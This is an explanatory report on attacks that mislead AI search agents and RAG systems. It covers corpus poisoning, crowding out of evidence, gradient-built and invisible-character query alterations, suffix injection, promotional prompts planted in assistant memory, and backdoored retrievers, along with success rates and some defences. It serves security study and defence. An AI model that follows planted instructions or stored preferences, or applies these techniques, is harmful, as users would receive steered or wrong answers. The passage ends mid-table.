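# How Search Agents Are Misled: Steered Queries and Withheld Evidence

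## How does a search agent work, and who can interfere with it?

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by issuing search queries, reading the results, and deciding each time whether to search again or answer. Commercial examples include OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to automated research, finds that such tools increasingly share one cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. They developed from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents when a question is asked and gives them to the model along with the question. Designers adopted RAG because a model's knowledge stops at the date its training data ends and has gaps even before then.

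Because a search agent relies on the documents it fetches, an adversary can mislead it without touching the model. The adversary can steer queries by influencing their wording, direction or number. It can also withhold evidence by keeping relevant documents from reaching the agent. The most useful evidence to withhold is counter-evidence, which is evidence against the conclusion the adversary wants. Designers sometimes make agents more reliant on fetched documents on purpose. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), a study of retrieval for research agents, instructs the agent to answer only from the retrieved documents and set aside its prior knowledge, which leaves an agent that obeys with nothing else to check the documents against.

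### One question through the loop

*Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the log of one short search. In the original question, called the root query, the user asks for the English name of a structure first built in the 16th century in the capital of a country that spent centuries under foreign rule. The structure was destroyed in an attack three years after completion, replaced within the century, and damaged again in the mid-17th century. The question names no place, but the agent, running on Alibaba's research model Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B-A3B, began by searching for "Fort Santiago".

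The search matched five pages out of a corpus of 100,195. The agent saw each as a card with a title, section headings and a short excerpt, and it opened one section from each of two pages. One passage dated the destruction to 1574 and the stone rebuilding to 1589–1592. The other dated the rebuilding to 1590–1593, but this difference didn't affect the answer. The agent checked the question's conditions against the passages, found them satisfied, and correctly answered "Fort Santiago". The question didn't supply that name, so it must have come from the model, and the search confirmed a guess. The agent never looked for another candidate, so it would not have read any evidence for one.

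A few symbols, adapted from *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026), describe the general loop. Let $Q$ be the root query and $h_{t-1}$ the history before round $t$, which contains all the reasoning, queries and documents so far. The initial history $h_0$ is empty.

1. The agent $\pi$ writes a reasoning step and a query: $(r_t, q_t) = \pi(Q, h_{t-1})$.
2. The retriever $R$ scores the documents in the corpus $\mathcal{D}$ against the query and returns the $k$ highest-scoring ones, the top-k: $D_t = R(q_t; \mathcal{D}, k)$.
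3. These join the history: $h_t = h_{t-1} + (r_t, q_t, D_t)$.
4. The agent searches again or stops. If it stops after round $T$, it writes the answer from $Q$ and $h_T$.

In the Fort Santiago log, $T$ was 1. Some systems send the retriever more than $q_t$. For example, the system that Xu, Hua and Xiao tested attaches $Q$ to every query.

The loop goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which gave Google's PaLM-540B three actions: search for a Wikipedia article, look up a string in it, and finish with an answer. Between actions the model wrote out its reasoning. The researchers checked a sample of failed runs by hand and found that, even with no adversary involved, 23% of the failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble reformulating its approach.

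Stopping is the least regulated step. According to *HALT* (2026), a paper on stopping rules, most systems leave the decision to the agent, and even agents trained by reinforcement learning often search more or less than the evidence requires. An agent that stops early can miss a fact it needed, and one that keeps searching uses more resources and may pick up distracting material.

### How the retriever chooses

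Wang and colleagues' agents received at most five results per query, so they did not see a document ranked sixth unless a later query returned it. The scoring rule therefore determines which documents an agent receives for each query. Two kinds of scoring rule are common.

Keyword scoring rates a document by the query words it contains. In its standard form, BM25, rare words add more to the score than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. The formula also discounts long documents, because they contain more words of every kind.

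Dense retrieval compares texts by meaning. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a direction in a high-dimensional space. The encoder is trained so that the embeddings of texts about similar things point in similar directions. The retriever embeds the query as $u$ and the document as $v$, then computes a score such as their cosine similarity, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. A dense retriever can match "doctor" to "physician", which BM25 cannot. Some systems combine the two methods and score each document by its rank in both.

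Both rules score a document by its resemblance to the query, without accounting for whether it is true or how its claims compare with those in other documents. An author who can guess the query can therefore tailor a document to raise its score. Commercial web search engines also use other signals, such as links.

### One round or many

Early RAG systems retrieved once, using the user's question as the query. In agentic search, as *ITER* (2026) describes it, each query depends on the search so far. Repeated search greatly improves accuracy on hard questions. Wang and colleagues tested the same Alibaba model with one retrieval and with repeated search, using BM25 for both. On their version of BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 difficult questions and a corpus of 100,195 pages, the model answered 2.2% of questions correctly with one retrieval and 34.7% with repeated search. On HotpotQA, whose questions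 require combining Wikipedia articles, accuracy rose from 29.9% to 43.7%.

A bad document can spoil an answer with one round of retrieval, but in a loop it can also affect later searches. The agent writes $q_2$ from $h_1$, which includes $D_1$, so the document can influence the next query and everything that query returns. Wang and colleagues gave their agents a manual with instructions to search next for whatever entity the last passage named. This is sound procedure for a chained question, but it also lets whoever wrote the passage influence the next query. Repeated search on BrowseComp-Plus averaged 64 model calls per question, so an early diversion can affect many later steps.

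A later query may also find what the first one missed. But agents miss a great deal even without an adversary. Depending on the system, their searches never turned up a relevant page for 42.7% to 46.5% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions. To the agent, a page that an adversary had suppressed would look much like an ordinary miss.

### Where an adversary can stand

The five positions below differ in reach. The last column gives the usual case.

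| Position | What the adversary can change | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing pages | Adds documents to the web, or to a corpus that collects from it | The agent's queries and history; in a private corpus, the competing documents |
| Editing pages that others own | Rewrites or removes statements in existing documents | The agent's queries; how long the edit will stand |
| Altering the query on its way | The words that reach the retriever, and so the documents that come back | The agent's reasoning and, unless it also intercepts the reply, the results |
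| Supplying the retriever | The score of any document for any query, with the corpus untouched | The deployed agent's reasoning; its live queries, if the user runs the retriever locally |
| Controlling ranking or access | The order of results, and whether a document appears at all | The agent's history; evidence that arrives by other routes |

Publishing takes the least privilege, and researchers have studied it most. Editing is also feasible. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, and points out that an insider could do the same to a company's private corpus. Training a retriever is expensive, so many users download one ready-made, and its supplier can build in a backdoor, a hidden response to some trigger in the question. Whoever controls ranking or access, such as the operator of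 a search engine, sees the queries it receives, and also sees the root query $Q$ if the system attaches it to each one.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sorted 135 works from May 2020 to April 2026 by a taxonomy they call SLOT. The letters stand for the surface where an attack enters, the layer where a defence acts, the objective (integrity, availability or confidentiality) and the target (queries known in advance, or a whole range of unknown ones). Each layer of defence mirrors a surface of attack, which makes the two easy to compare:

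| Point in the pipeline | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| The stored knowledge, before retrieval | 42 | 4 |
| Retrieval itself | 5 | 12 |
| Retrieved text in the model's context | 1 | 21 |
| Extraction of private content | 16 | 19 |

Most attacks start with the corpus, but hardly any defences do. Many of the later defences look for text that seems abnormal, while recent planted documents are fluent and fit their surroundings. Of the 64 attacks, 31 target queries that the attacker does not know in advance, while only 2 of the 56 defences address such queries. This second gap is the more serious one for search agents, because they write their own queries and no defender can list them beforehand. The table counts papers, not how often anyone mounts such attacks.

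SLOT has no separate category for withheld evidence. The survey classifies an attack by the first point where it intervenes, so it groups documents planted to push others out of the top-k with documents planted to assert a falsehood. Altered queries and tampered retrievers fall under retrieval itself, where the survey found five attack papers.

### What sets this apart from planted instructions and from falsehood

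The best-known attack on agents that read the web is prompt injection, in which an adversary hides an instruction in a page and the model follows it as if the user had given it. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, another survey, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) observe that a malicious document can carry an instruction, respond to a trigger, or serve as misleading evidence. All three kinds reach the agent in the same way, but they need different defenses. For example, a filter that removes instructions won't stop a page that contains only misleading evidence.

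Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search*, propose a test for separating the effect of a document's instructions from the effect of its other content. The experimenter copies the document, keeping the facts and formatting but removing anything that reads as an instruction, then runs the agent repeatedly on each version. If the attacker's goal occurs more often with the original, the instruction contributed. They reserve the term evidence poisoning for cases where a "false or selected claim" changes the answer without an instruction from the attacker, and ranking manipulation for cases where the facts stay fixed and the attacker promotes or suppresses sources.

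When a plain falsehood misleads an agent, the false statement is somewhere in what the agent reads, and a fact-checker could in principle find it. Query steering and withheld evidence often accompany falsehoods, but they can also mislead an agent without one. Every page in the agent's history may be accurate while its answer is wrong, because the agent never received the page that would have corrected it.

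### PoisonedRAG, and how to measure an attack

The reference point for this literature is a 2024 experiment by Zou and colleagues. Their adversary can add texts to the corpus but can neither read the corpus nor query the model. It picks a question and a wrong answer in advance. Each planted text must rank in the top-k results for that question and lead the model to the chosen answer. The researchers planted five texts for each of 100 questions in a corpus of 2,681,468. PaLM 2 and GPT-4 gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions, and Vicuna-7B, a small open model, did so for 88%. These models are old, and they retrieved only once per question. A later paper, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), limits the adversary to one text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks.

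The 97% is an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the adversary's intended output appears. Zou and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the target answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply. When human readers judged GPT-4's replies, the rate was 92%.

The model read five documents per question, and the adversary planted five. On average the planted texts took 96% of the places, so the model saw almost nothing else. The attack thus combined false evidence with crowding out, which withholds evidence by filling the top-k so that other documents no longer fit. The success rate does not separate the two effects. For comparison, the researchers also planted texts that matched the question closely but asserted nothing. These took all five places, so the model lost every legitimate document. The attack success rate was only 3%, but it does not record whether the model answered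 from memory, answered wrongly or declined.

Damage of that kind calls for other measures. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference answer, usually after evening out capitals and punctuation, and a fall in it shows harm even where the adversary had no particular answer in mind. It is strict: in the failed runs that Yao and colleagues examined, 29% of the answers were right but worded differently from the reference. Some experiments therefore add F1, which gives credit for overlapping words, or have a second language model judge the answers. Recall@k looks at the retriever instead of the answer:

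$$\text{Recall@}k = \frac{\text{relevant legitimate documents in the top-}k}{\text{all relevant legitimate documents}}$$

A successful withholding attack lowers recall. *PoisonedRAG* uses "recall" differently, to mean the share of planted texts that the retriever returns, so a high value in that paper means the attack is working.

Xu and colleagues warn in their survey that success rates from different papers can't be ranked against each other, because the attackers have different budgets and access. Even within one experiment, the success rate depends on the stage at which it is measured. Qian and colleagues reproduce results from a test on the model Qwen3-8B with 200 attempts to promote a document. Of these attempts, 91.0% succeeded at retrieval, 62.5% still succeeded after a second ranking step, and 48.0% affected the generated answer.

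## Why does missing evidence mislead when everything shown is true?

A set of accurate pages can mislead because the weight of evidence depends on how it reached the reader as well as on what it reports. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, makes room for this. In its odds form it reads:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{shown})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{shown})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{shown} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{shown} \mid \text{false})}$$

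"Shown" means that the reader received these particular documents. Readers can easily confuse this with a different event, that the studies came out as they did. Confusing the two is harmless only if whoever picked the documents ignored their results.

### Ten studies, five of them shown

Suppose ten studies have tested a claim. Each study independently supports the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. The agent initially gives the claim a 0.5 probability of being true, then retrieves five of the studies, all of which support it. The agent's new belief depends on how it assumes those five studies reached the agent.

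| What the agent assumes or knows | P(shown) if true | P(shown) if false | Ratio | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five are a random draw | 0.0778 | 0.0102 | 7.59 | 0.884 |
| There is a 20% chance that someone filtered them | 0.229 | 0.0816 | 2.81 | 0.737 |
| Someone certainly filtered them | 0.834 | 0.367 | 2.27 | 0.694 |
| The other five oppose the claim | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 1 | 0.5 |

With a random draw, each supporting study multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Five of them multiply the odds by $1.5^5 \approx 7.59$, which takes even odds to 7.59 to 1, or a belief of 0.884.

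In this example, a filterer shows five supporting studies whenever at least five exist. An agent that is certain the studies were filtered learns only that at least five of the ten support the claim. By the binomial distribution, that happens with probability 0.834 if the claim is true and 0.367 if it is false, so the five studies are much weaker evidence than they look.

The agent with a 20% suspicion of filtering takes a weighted average of the two cases. If the claim is true, the probability of what it sees is 0.8 × 0.0778 + 0.2 × 0.834 = 0.229, and the same sum for a false claim gives 0.0816. The suspicion moves the agent's estimate more than three quarters of the way from 0.884 toward 0.694. Five supporting studies out of five are rare in a random draw, but a filterer can often produce them, so seeing them raises the probability of filtering from 20% to 77%.

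Once the agent learns that the other five studies oppose the claim, the evidence balances and its belief returns to 0.5. No study in the example is false or badly reported. The agent that reached 0.884 did its arithmetic correctly but made a wrong assumption about how the studies were selected.

Filtering gets easier as the pool grows. If twenty studies existed instead of ten, someone filtering the evidence could find five supporting studies with probability 0.9997 if the claim were true and 0.949 if it were false. An agent certain that the evidence was filtered should then raise its probability for the claim only from 0.5 to 0.513. On the web, anyone who wants five documents in favour of a disputed claim can probably find them, in which case their existence is hardly evidence for it.

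### When hiding evidence fails

In the 1980s, economists worked out how a reader should treat a sender who has an interest in the outcome, and their first results were reassuring. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may stay silent or make a vague statement, but may not lie.

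Suppose the seller states that there are at least six apples. If there were seven, the seller could truthfully have claimed at least seven and charged more, so the buyer concludes that there are exactly six. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a seller who states nothing has an empty box. Sellers therefore gain nothing by hiding the number, and any seller with apples does better to disclose it.

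The general proof works by contradiction. Suppose two sellers whose goods differ in quality made the same statement. Buyers could not tell them apart and would pay a price between the two values. The better seller could get more by proving its quality, so it would stop making the shared statement. Buyers need no past experience of the seller to reason this way, only an understanding of its motive.

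Grossman says the result holds only if disclosure is free and buyers can check statements at no cost after the sale, so that a seller can guarantee them. Grossman adds in a footnote that a law requiring sellers to disclose might help when a house has so many possible defects that the buyer has no idea what to ask about.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who holds $N$ pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. In equilibrium the buyer suspects that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything relevant. Milgrom points out that the model makes a strong assumption, in effect that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

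A second model in the same paper is closer to search, because the buyer can take in only $k$ of the $N$ pieces. The salesman shows the $k$ most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The agent that is certain its evidence was filtered reasons the same way about the ten studies. If it received four supporting studies and one opposing, it would conclude that the sender had run out of supporting ones and that all five hidden studies oppose the claim. Its belief would fall to 0.308, while the belief of an agent that took the same five as a random draw would rise to 0.771. Scepticism protects the buyer from being misled on average, but the buyer still does not learn everything the salesman knows.

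### When hiding evidence succeeds

The sceptical buyer can treat silence as bad news because the buyer knows the seller has the facts. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing future earnings. One explanation is that investors cannot tell whether a manager has any information to disclose. Managers with bad news can then stay silent, because investors may think they have nothing to disclose.

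The apple seller can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and the seller has counted the apples only with probability $p$. A seller who has not counted has nothing to disclose. One who has counted stays silent if the number is below some threshold. Write the threshold as a fraction $t$ of 100. At the threshold the seller gains nothing either way, so $t$ must equal the buyer's estimate for a silent seller's box:

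$$t = \frac{(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + p\,t\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{(1-p) + p\,t}$$

The numerator adds the uncounted boxes, which are half full on average, to the counted boxes below the threshold, which average $t/2$. If sellers count half the time, $t = \sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 41 apples. A seller who has counted only five apples can stay silent and be paid for 41. The buyer's estimate of 41 is the correct average over all silent sellers, but the buyer still overpays whenever the seller is hiding a bad count. If sellers count 90% of the time, the threshold drops to about 24, and it approaches zero as that share approaches 100%.

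Whether missing evidence misleads therefore depends on what the reader knows about the sender. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, finds that the threshold for withholding falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces high quality and keeps quiet about low quality, so the buyer cannot tell whether silence means low quality or an inconclusive test. A search that returns no opposing evidence is similarly ambiguous because there may be none, the retriever may have missed it, or someone may have suppressed it.

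### Rival senders

A reader might also rely on the sender's opponents. In the ten-study example, someone who wants the claim rejected has a reason to show the five opposing studies. The agent would then see all ten studies and arrive at 0.5 without suspecting anyone.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows that competition between the parties can reduce or even remove the reader's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication if their interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the reader is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. In other settings, the reader needs both competition and sophisticated scepticism.

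Rivals may leave out the same evidence. Two companies that sell similar drugs would each publish faults found only in the other's drug, but both may want to hide a side effect that the drugs share. An agent can take the opponent's role by searching for evidence both for and against a claim, but the search against it helps only if someone has published the opposing evidence and the retriever can return it.

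### Which assumptions a search agent fails to meet

| Assumption | Where it appears | A search agent's position |
|---|---|---|
| Senders cannot lie, and readers can check at no cost | Grossman, Milgrom | Fails. Anyone can publish a falsehood, and the agent often has only other search results to check it against |
| Disclosure is free | Grossman | Holds in part. Publishing is cheap, but a document also has to win a place in the top-k |
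| The reader knows that the sender has evidence | Grossman, Milgrom | Usually fails. Public registers that list clinical trials before the results are in are an exception |
| The reader knows what to ask about | Grossman | Often fails, since people search for things they know little about |
| The reader can take in all the evidence | Milgrom's first model | Fails. The agent receives only the top-k for each query |
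| Opposed parties can both reach the reader | Milgrom and Roberts | Uncertain. An adversary may crowd one of them out |
| The reader draws conclusions from silence | Grossman, Milgrom | Has to be tested on agents |

The third row matters most for withheld evidence. A search agent seldom knows how many studies exist or who holds them, so, like Dye's investors, it can be misled by what is hidden even if it reasons perfectly.

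Unlike the senders in all these models, who withhold their own evidence, an adversary in a search system can withhold someone else's. Researchers may publish an opposing study, only for planted documents to push it out of the top-k. The agent then can't learn anything from the researchers' motives, because they didn't withhold the study. To draw the right conclusion, the agent would have to suspect a third party that it may have no reason to think exists.

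The agent also cannot treat every gap as a sign of suppressed evidence. An agent that did so would give up many sound conclusions, because searches often miss relevant pages even with no adversary. How suspicious the agent should be depends on how often evidence is suppressed, which it usually cannot measure.

### People who see a filtered sample

The theory also depends on readers thinking about the missing evidence at all. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people do, using a laboratory experiment at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average accurately. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computerised source then showed them all the remaining numbers on the guessed side of 100, adding others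 at random if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

In one of the eight tasks, a participant who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The source would have shown any other number above 100, so the two hidden numbers had to be below 100. Numbers below 100 average 70, so the best estimate was (520 + 140)/6 = 110, while the average of the visible numbers was 130.

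Enke compared 74 people in this condition with 38 in a control group, who saw the same numbers plus a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden one. The two groups had equivalent information. In the task above, the control group's mean answer was 109.79 and the other group's was 119.36, almost halfway to the plain average. On a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 means ignoring the hidden numbers completely, seeing the filtered sample raised neglect by 0.4 to 0.6 over all eight tasks, depending on the statistical method.

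The averages combine two main groups of people, those who correctly account for the missing evidence and those who ignore it completely. Enke pooled the filtered group with two variants of it and looked for the rule that best fitted each person's answers. For 60% of participants, that rule was one of these two extremes. The answers were noisy, and only 53% of participants followed any rule consistently. Of these, 87% fell at one of the two extremes, so few people made a steady partial correction.

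Difficulty with the arithmetic does not explain most of this. Almost 80% of participants could give the correct average for numbers drawn only from above or below 100. When the source hid numbers at random, which removed the selection problem, people ignored the hidden numbers to about the same extent. Harder sums did increase neglect, even when every hidden number had to be a 70 and correcting for them was equally easy. Enke concludes that many participants never thought of the hidden numbers.

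People neglected the hidden numbers as much as before even after completing six tasks and learning the true answer after each round. A later experiment, *Everyday Econometricians* by Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), also found strong selection neglect in an investment game where players learned from other people's outcomes.

A one-line hint worked better than feedback. When Enke reminded participants on screen to pay attention to the draws the source had not shown, median neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.10 and mean neglect from 0.50 to 0.30. They already knew the filtering rule and how many draws were missing, so the hint only had to direct their attention to those facts. A search agent given the same hint would usually know neither the filtering rule nor how much evidence was missing.

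## Can the query or the retriever be tampered with?

Before the agent reads any documents, an adversary can alter the query that reaches the retriever, plant a preference in an assistant's memory, or supply the retriever itself. The agent can then answer wrongly even if the corpus contains all the evidence it should and the agent reasons soundly about the documents it receives.

### How added text moves a query

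Adding text to a query changes the direction of its embedding, which can reorder a dense retriever's ranking of the whole corpus. Many encoders compute an embedding by averaging one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), so a few added tokens can change a short question's embedding a lot.

Here is a simplified example in two dimensions. Suppose the question and the passage with the correct answer both have the embedding $(1, 0)$, and the adversary wants to promote a passage at $(0.6, 0.8)$. The cosine similarity to the question is 1 for the correct passage and 0.6 for the other. The adversary now adds text that points along $(0, 1)$ and makes up a share $w$ of the average, so the query becomes $(1-w, w)$. The promoted passage outranks the correct one when

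$$0.6(1-w) + 0.8w > 1-w,$$

which holds once $w$ exceeds one third.

An adversary who wants to withhold the correct passage has to do more than promote another one. If the agent sees ten results, one promoted passage displaces only the tenth. The adversary has to move the query far enough that ten other passages outrank the correct one.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models*, pursued both goals at once. Their method, Gradient Guided Prompt Perturbation (GGPP), searches for a short prefix $a$ to put in front of a question $u$. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the encoder, $e'$ the embedding of the passage that the adversary wants to promote, and $e$ the embedding of the correct passage. For one of the encoders they tested, the search minimises

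$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \cos(e', \mathcal{M}(a \Vert u)) + \lambda \cos(e, \mathcal{M}(a \Vert u)),$$

where $\Vert$ joins two texts. The first cosine rewards a query that points towards the chosen passage, and the second penalises one that still points towards the correct passage. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them and is 1 by default. The search stops once the chosen passage has entered the top-k and the correct one has left it.

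GGPP finds the prefix using gradients, which measure how a small change in each token would change $\mathcal{L}$. The adversary therefore needs the encoder's parameters, the question and both passages, but not the rest of the corpus.

The researchers tested GGPP on four encoders, with questions about actors, basketball players, books and Nobel laureates. They kept only questions for which the retriever normally found the correct passage. The prefixes were five tokens long for three encoders and ten for the fourth. The chosen passage reached the top ten in 19.8% to 88.6% of cases. SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which was among the best encoders available at the time, had both the lowest rate, 19.8% on books, and one of the higher rates, 71.6% on Nobel laureates. A strong encoder is therefore not reliably safe, and results on one kind of question are a poor guide to results on another.

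Hu and colleagues also trained two classifiers to recognise the prefixes from activity inside the encoder. On the actor questions with the encoder GPT-J-6B, the one that needed less computation caught 94.6% of the altered queries, and 94.4% of the queries it flagged were altered. Half of the test queries carried a GGPP prefix, so these figures imply that the classifier also flagged about 5.6% of the harmless queries. At these rates, if only one query in 1,000 carried a prefix, about one flagged query in 60 would be an attack. The classifiers learned from GGPP's prefixes, so the results may not carry over to text that an adversary produced another way.

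### Characters that nobody sees

A user may notice stray words at the front of an altered query. *RAG-Pull* (Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli, 2025) avoids this by using Unicode characters that don't show on screen. The attack targets coding assistants that fetch example code before writing their own. To get the assistant to fetch and reuse a snippet with a security flaw, the adversary can put invisible characters in the user's query, the snippet, or both.

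This adversary doesn't need the encoder's parameters. It submits many candidate versions to the encoder, checks the similarity scores and keeps the changes that raise them. When changing the query, it also favors changes that make the query less similar to the snippet that would normally rank first. The adversary may not know which snippet that is, but it can write a plausible stand-in. The attack requires unlimited use of the same encoder the victim uses and a way to change the query or plant the snippet. The researchers suggest that a website offering to improve prompts could alter queries, and that anyone who can contribute to a public code repository could plant the snippet.

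When both the query and the snippet were changed, the retriever returned the flawed snippet in up to 100% of trials, and the assistant reproduced it in up to 99.44%. Changing only one also shifted the results, but did not produce rates this high.

The method works only if the encoder keeps invisible characters when it splits text into tokens. Stripping them from both queries and documents before embedding should therefore remove the effect and barely change ordinary text. A program that compares the underlying characters would detect tampering that a person reading the query log would miss.

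### One suffix for every question

An adversary using GGPP has to know the user's question in advance. *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by combining prompt injection with database poisoning. The adversary picks a target question and a false answer, then plants a few passages that open with the target question and support the false answer. The adversary then adds the same suffix to every query, whatever the user asked.

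The suffix contains the target question, which moves the query's embedding towards the planted passages. It also includes an instruction to answer that question instead of the user's. An attempt counts as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the reply.

In the standard setup, the adversary plants five passages and the model reads the five top-ranked passages. The researchers tested a common dense retriever, Contriever, with questions from three datasets and eight models, including Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The attack's success rate averaged 98.1% across the 24 model-dataset pairs, and the lowest rate was 89%. On the same tests, PoisonedRAG, whose adversary must know each question beforehand, averaged 92%.

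Much of this happens because the planted passages crowd out legitimate ones. They took all five places in the results on HotpotQA, 99.2% of the places on Natural Questions and 83.6% on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. On the first two datasets, the models therefore saw almost no legitimate evidence on any subject. In a smaller test, two planted passages made the attack succeed more than 95% of the time on those two datasets. On MS MARCO, the success rate rose from about 30% with one passage to over 90% with five. Showing the model more results helped in some cases. Qwen2.5-7B gave the false answer in 97% of MS MARCO trials with five results and in 82% with ten.

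The 98.1% average rests on only three target questions, because Wang and colleagues used one per dataset. They also report that some models outside the main comparison did worse, and that models prone to refusing stayed near 0%. The tests don't show how much of the effect comes from moving the query and how much from the instruction, because the suffix always combined the two.

When no passages are planted, the suffix's effect varies widely. Llama-3.1-8B drifted to the target question's subject in 98% of HotpotQA trials but only 15% of MS MARCO trials, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly ever did. The nine suffix-only results average 45.8%, which the paper compares with the 98.1%. This comparison makes the suffix alone look more effective than it is, because the 45.8% counts any reply containing a keyword from the target question, while the 98.1% counts only replies that give the false answer.

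The three methods presuppose quite different access:

| Method | What the adversary changes | What it needs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGPP | A prefix on one known question | The encoder's parameters, the correct passage and the passage to promote | Chosen passage in the top ten in 19.8–88.6% of cases |
| RAG-Pull | Invisible characters in the query, the code or both | Unlimited scoring by the same encoder, and a tool that handles queries or a way into the code collection | Up to 100% retrieved and 99.44% reproduced |
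| PIDP-Attack | A suffix on every query, plus five planted passages | A position on the query's path and a way into the corpus | False answer in 98.1% of trials on average |

PIDP-Attack assumes that the adversary can alter queries in transit, which could be done through a compromised plugin, a proxy server or any other software that rewrites requests before passing them on. This is a strong assumption, since the attack also requires access to the corpus. The attack is also easy to notice, because a user who asks about tax law and receives the name of a film director will know that something has gone wrong. But an adversary who can alter queries this way could also read each one and tailor the change to it, which would be harder to notice.

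All three experiments retrieved once per question. In a search agent, the effect would depend on where the query is altered. If an adversary alters the root query $Q$ before the agent reads it, the agent sees the added text when it plans the search. If software between the agent and the retriever alters a query, the agent's history records the query $q_t$ that it wrote, but the retriever answers the altered one. The agent may notice that the results don't fit and search again, but the same software would alter the next query too. Comparing the queries the agent sent with those the retriever received would expose this second kind of tampering.

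### Preferences planted in memory

Companies are already trying a simpler way to influence which sources assistants prefer. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, written to store a promotional message in an assistant's memory. Microsoft calls this practice AI recommendation poisoning.

The tampering usually starts with a button on a web page that offers to summarise the page with AI. Clicking it opens the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt requests the summary but also instructs the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source on its subject. If the assistant saves this, it will treat it as the user's preference in later conversations. The most aggressive prompts included whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to store.

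The search loop's initial history $h_0$ is then no longer empty, so the agent has the stored preference in its context when it writes its first query. It might add the company's name to the query, open the company's page before others, or cite it even when a better source exists. This would steer the search long after the click, without access to the encoder, the network or the corpus.

Whether it does so in practice is unknown. Microsoft counted attempts and didn't measure their effect on later answers. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Its account of a finance chief who signs a large contract on an assistant's biased advice uses a fictitious vendor. Since the prompts came from links in emails, the count also doesn't show how common the buttons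 are on the web.

The report is better evidence that businesses have a motive to do this and can do it easily. Every prompt came from a real business, including health and financial services and one security vendor. Free tools generate the buttons, and the toolmakers market these tools to website owners as search optimisation for language models. Microsoft also points out that many of the sites have comments and forums, so an assistant that trusts the site may also trust what strangers post there.

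Unlike an altered query, a planted preference leaves a trace that the user can find. Most assistants with a memory let users view and delete saved entries. Security teams can also search email and chat for links that lead to an assistant and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Neither check shows which earlier answers the preference affected.

### A retriever with a backdoor

The supplier of a retriever can influence results without touching the query. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu and colleagues study a published retriever in which a single word in the question triggers a backdoor. The supplier cannot change the user's corpus, the agent or its prompts. Several earlier retriever backdoors promoted documents the attacker had inserted, but this one uses only documents already in the corpus. The supplier must know roughly what the corpus contains, which is easy for Wikipedia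 or published papers and harder for a company's private files.

Training combines two objectives:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_a \mathcal{L}_a$$

The first term rewards normal retrieval on ordinary questions. The second, weighted by $\lambda_a$, rewards the supplier's chosen behaviour on questions that contain the trigger. The retriever therefore learns to work normally unless a question contains the trigger.

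A trigger in the user's question also has to stay in the search as the agent writes new queries. In the system that Xu and colleagues tested, it always does, because the system includes the root query in every search. The results may not carry over to systems that send only the agent's own words, where the trigger would be missing whenever the agent left it out.

The researchers trained retrievers for three aims and tested them with an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a Wikipedia corpus. The table gives F1 scores on 1,000 HotpotQA questions per test and, where reported, the average number of searches per question. The first two rows are for the retriever E5 with the trigger "author". Figures are comparable only within a row because each aim had its own test.

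| Aim | F1, original retriever | F1, backdoored, no trigger | F1, backdoored, with trigger | Searches without and with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
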